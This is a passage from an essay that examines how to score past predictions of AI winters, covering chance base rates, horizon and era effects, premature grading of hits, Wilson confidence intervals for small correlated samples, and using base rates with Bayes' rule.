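| 10 years | 1960–2016 (57) | 1964–73 and 1977–86 (20) | 35% | 18% |
| 20 years | 1960–2006 (47) | 1960–86 (27) | 57% | 43% |

By the usual dates, the 15 calls beat chance at every horizon, with 38% against 16%, 70% against 35%, and 90% against 57%. The twenty-year figures show why this may not reflect skill. Every year from 1960 to 1986 was followed by the start of a winter within twenty years, and no year from 1987 to 2006 was. At that horizon, a call made before 1987 is therefore a hit and a later one is a false alarm, whatever the reasoning behind it. Nine of the ten resolved calls were made before 1987, which is why the hit rate is 90%. It would be lower if more predictions from the 1990s had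 survived.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that other teams had written after the fact from news reports to test language models' forecasting. News reports cover events that happened more than events that didn't, and on one such set of questions even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right. Predictions of stagnation taken from histories of the AI winters have a similar defect, because those histories are more likely to include the warnings that came true.

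A longer horizon also changes which period the figures describe. The twenty-year rate excludes every call after 2006, including all the doubts about deep learning. If we use only the years from 1960 to 2006, the chance rates at five, ten and twenty years are 21%, 43% and 57%, so a longer horizon does make success easier in that period. In the table of calls, using only the ten made by 1991 raises the five-year funding rate from 38% to 50%. More than a third of the apparent improvement between five and ten years therefore comes from dropping three recent false alarms. The calls of 2018 can't be judged at twenty years until 2038, so the effects of horizon and era can't be fully separated.

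The scoring rules affect the chance rate as much as the hit rate. The rule that a winter must begin after the call counts against Brooks, who said in 1991, in the middle of a winter, that traditional AI had already stalled. If a call also counted as a hit when a winter was already under way, using the usual end dates of 1980 and 1993, the five-year hit rate would rise to 6/13, or 46%. But 24 of the 62 possible years would produce a hit, so the chance rate would rise to 39%. This rule would be fairer to people describing a current stall, but it would remove most of the callers' advantage over chance.

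A good score is also weak evidence of skill if the predictions were safe. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% but notes that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. The safe way to predict AI stagnation is to give a vague warning with a distant date or no date at all.

### Hits that arrive early

Hits can arrive early and false alarms can't, so grading recent calls too soon inflates the hit rate.

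Paleka and colleagues found this problem in an existing test of language models. The test covered questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including some with later deadlines, such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Such a question could resolve by January 2024 only if the answer was yes, so anyone who knew the grading date could work out the answer without forecasting. At least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early like this. In another team's test, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if a grader could by now confirm the answer, whatever it turned out to be. For stall calls, this means counting a call only after its horizon has ended.

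A hypothetical third winter beginning in 2026 shows the size of the error. Among call years whose five-year horizon is complete, only 2021 would become a hit, raising the chance rate from 10/62 to 11/62, or 18%. A grader who also counted early hits would add 2022 through 2025, all as hits because a winter had come within five years of each, and the rate would be 15/66, or 23%. If no winter had begun in 2026, the grader would not have counted those four years.

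Counting hits before the horizon has ended causes a larger error at longer horizons. If there were a winter in 2026, the ten-year chance rate would be 21/57 (37%) using only complete horizons and 30/66 (45%) with early hits included. In the table of 15 calls, including early hits would make all five calls since 2018 ten-year hits and raise the funding rate from 7/10 (70%) to 12/15 (80%). Those five calls could not yet have lowered the rate, because their ten years aren't over.

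These early hits need to be left out only when calculating a rate, and only until the calls made at the same time have had an equal chance to fail. If a winter began in 2026, Eden would have been right three years after he spoke. A strict grader would accept that but still list his call as unresolved at the five-year horizon.

### How much two winters can tell us

With so few calls, even a perfectly fair score would be imprecise. Statisticians express this with an interval, a range of underlying rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. Wilson's version suits small samples. If *p* is the observed share of hits and *n* the number of calls, the interval runs between

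[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 hits in 10, the five-year result without the three works that may have helped to cause cuts, it runs from about 11% to 60%. The chance rate of 16% lies inside this range, so the result is compatible with pure luck. It is also compatible with callers who are right more often than not.

The hit rate is slightly higher for the full list, at 5 in 13. The interval, about 18% to 64%, lies just above the chance rate, and a hasty reader could take this as evidence that skeptics have foresight.

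But these predictions violate the formula's assumption that each one succeeds or fails independently. The 3 hits in 10, which are the warnings by Winston, by McDermott, and by Minsky and Schank, all refer to the same AI winter. If DARPA and investors had kept funding AI until 1990, all three would have failed and the score would have been 0 out of 10. These researchers also knew the same field and could see the same inflated expectations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

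Grouping calls from the same period gives a rough idea of the effect. The ten calls fall into four groups: three from 1960–65, three from 1982–84, one from 1991 and three from 2018–19. Within each group, all calls have the same five-year funding grade, so the result is one success in four, with a Wilson interval of about 5% to 70%. The grouping is crude, and another grader might group the calls differently, but four is closer than ten to the number of separate tests we have.

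Adding more quotations would not help much. Another 50 warnings from 1984 would reveal a good deal about opinion that year, but the number of winters would still be two, or one if Haigh is right. Predictions from quiet years such as 1978 or 1996 would help more, because the record has few of them.

### Whether past calls say anything about new ones

Some people think calculating a hit rate is a mistake, however carefully it's done. AI as Normal Technology, the site of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this objection in an essay on overconfidence among deep learning researchers. For decades, people told those researchers that neural networks couldn't do certain things, and the researchers often proved them wrong. The essay suggests that they now expect every new doubt to be wrong too.

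Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles have changed. In the 1980s, neural network researchers already had nearly all the core technical ideas but lacked large datasets and fast computers, which came later. Many of today's obstacles are partly social. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a team of data scientists working on car loans who struggled even to decide what their system should predict. In medicine or driving, a single failure can be catastrophic, so good average performance on a test is not enough. More computing power solved earlier problems, but that is weak evidence that it will solve these.

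This is a good argument against dismissing skeptics just because earlier ones were wrong, and it applies equally to predicting a winter just because there have been winters before. Haigh attributes AI's early vulnerability to its reliance on a few government sponsors, and thinks the field relied on them largely because it had produced little that anyone could sell. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of about $30 billion, so one agency's decision could hardly harm AI now as much as DARPA's decisions did in the 1970s. But companies now borrow heavily to build data centres, which exposes AI to lenders in a way it wasn't in 1974.

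Past calls are still useful despite the objection, because a base rate, the frequency of an event in past cases, is only a starting point for judging a new case. A forecaster can reasonably move far from it, as Grunewald did when he gave a 5% chance of a winter by 2030, about seven years ahead. By the usual dates, 14 of the 60 years from 1960 to 2019, or 23%, were followed by the start of a winter within seven years. His figure is much lower, so he needed reasons to think that the 2020s differ from the past, and readers can examine those reasons.

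Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The five-year chance rate of 16% corresponds to odds of 10 to 52. Suppose a warning sign, such as a steep rise in AI companies' borrowing costs, were three times as likely to appear shortly before a winter as at other times. The odds after seeing it would be 30 to 52, a probability of 37%. Someone who accepts Haigh's chronology would start from 8% and reach 21% on the same evidence.

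The factor of three is invented, and two AI winters are too few to measure the real factor. Anyone who thinks a particular sign matters has to explain how it would lead funding to fall or progress to stop. Readers can check that explanation against what lenders, companies and researchers are doing now.
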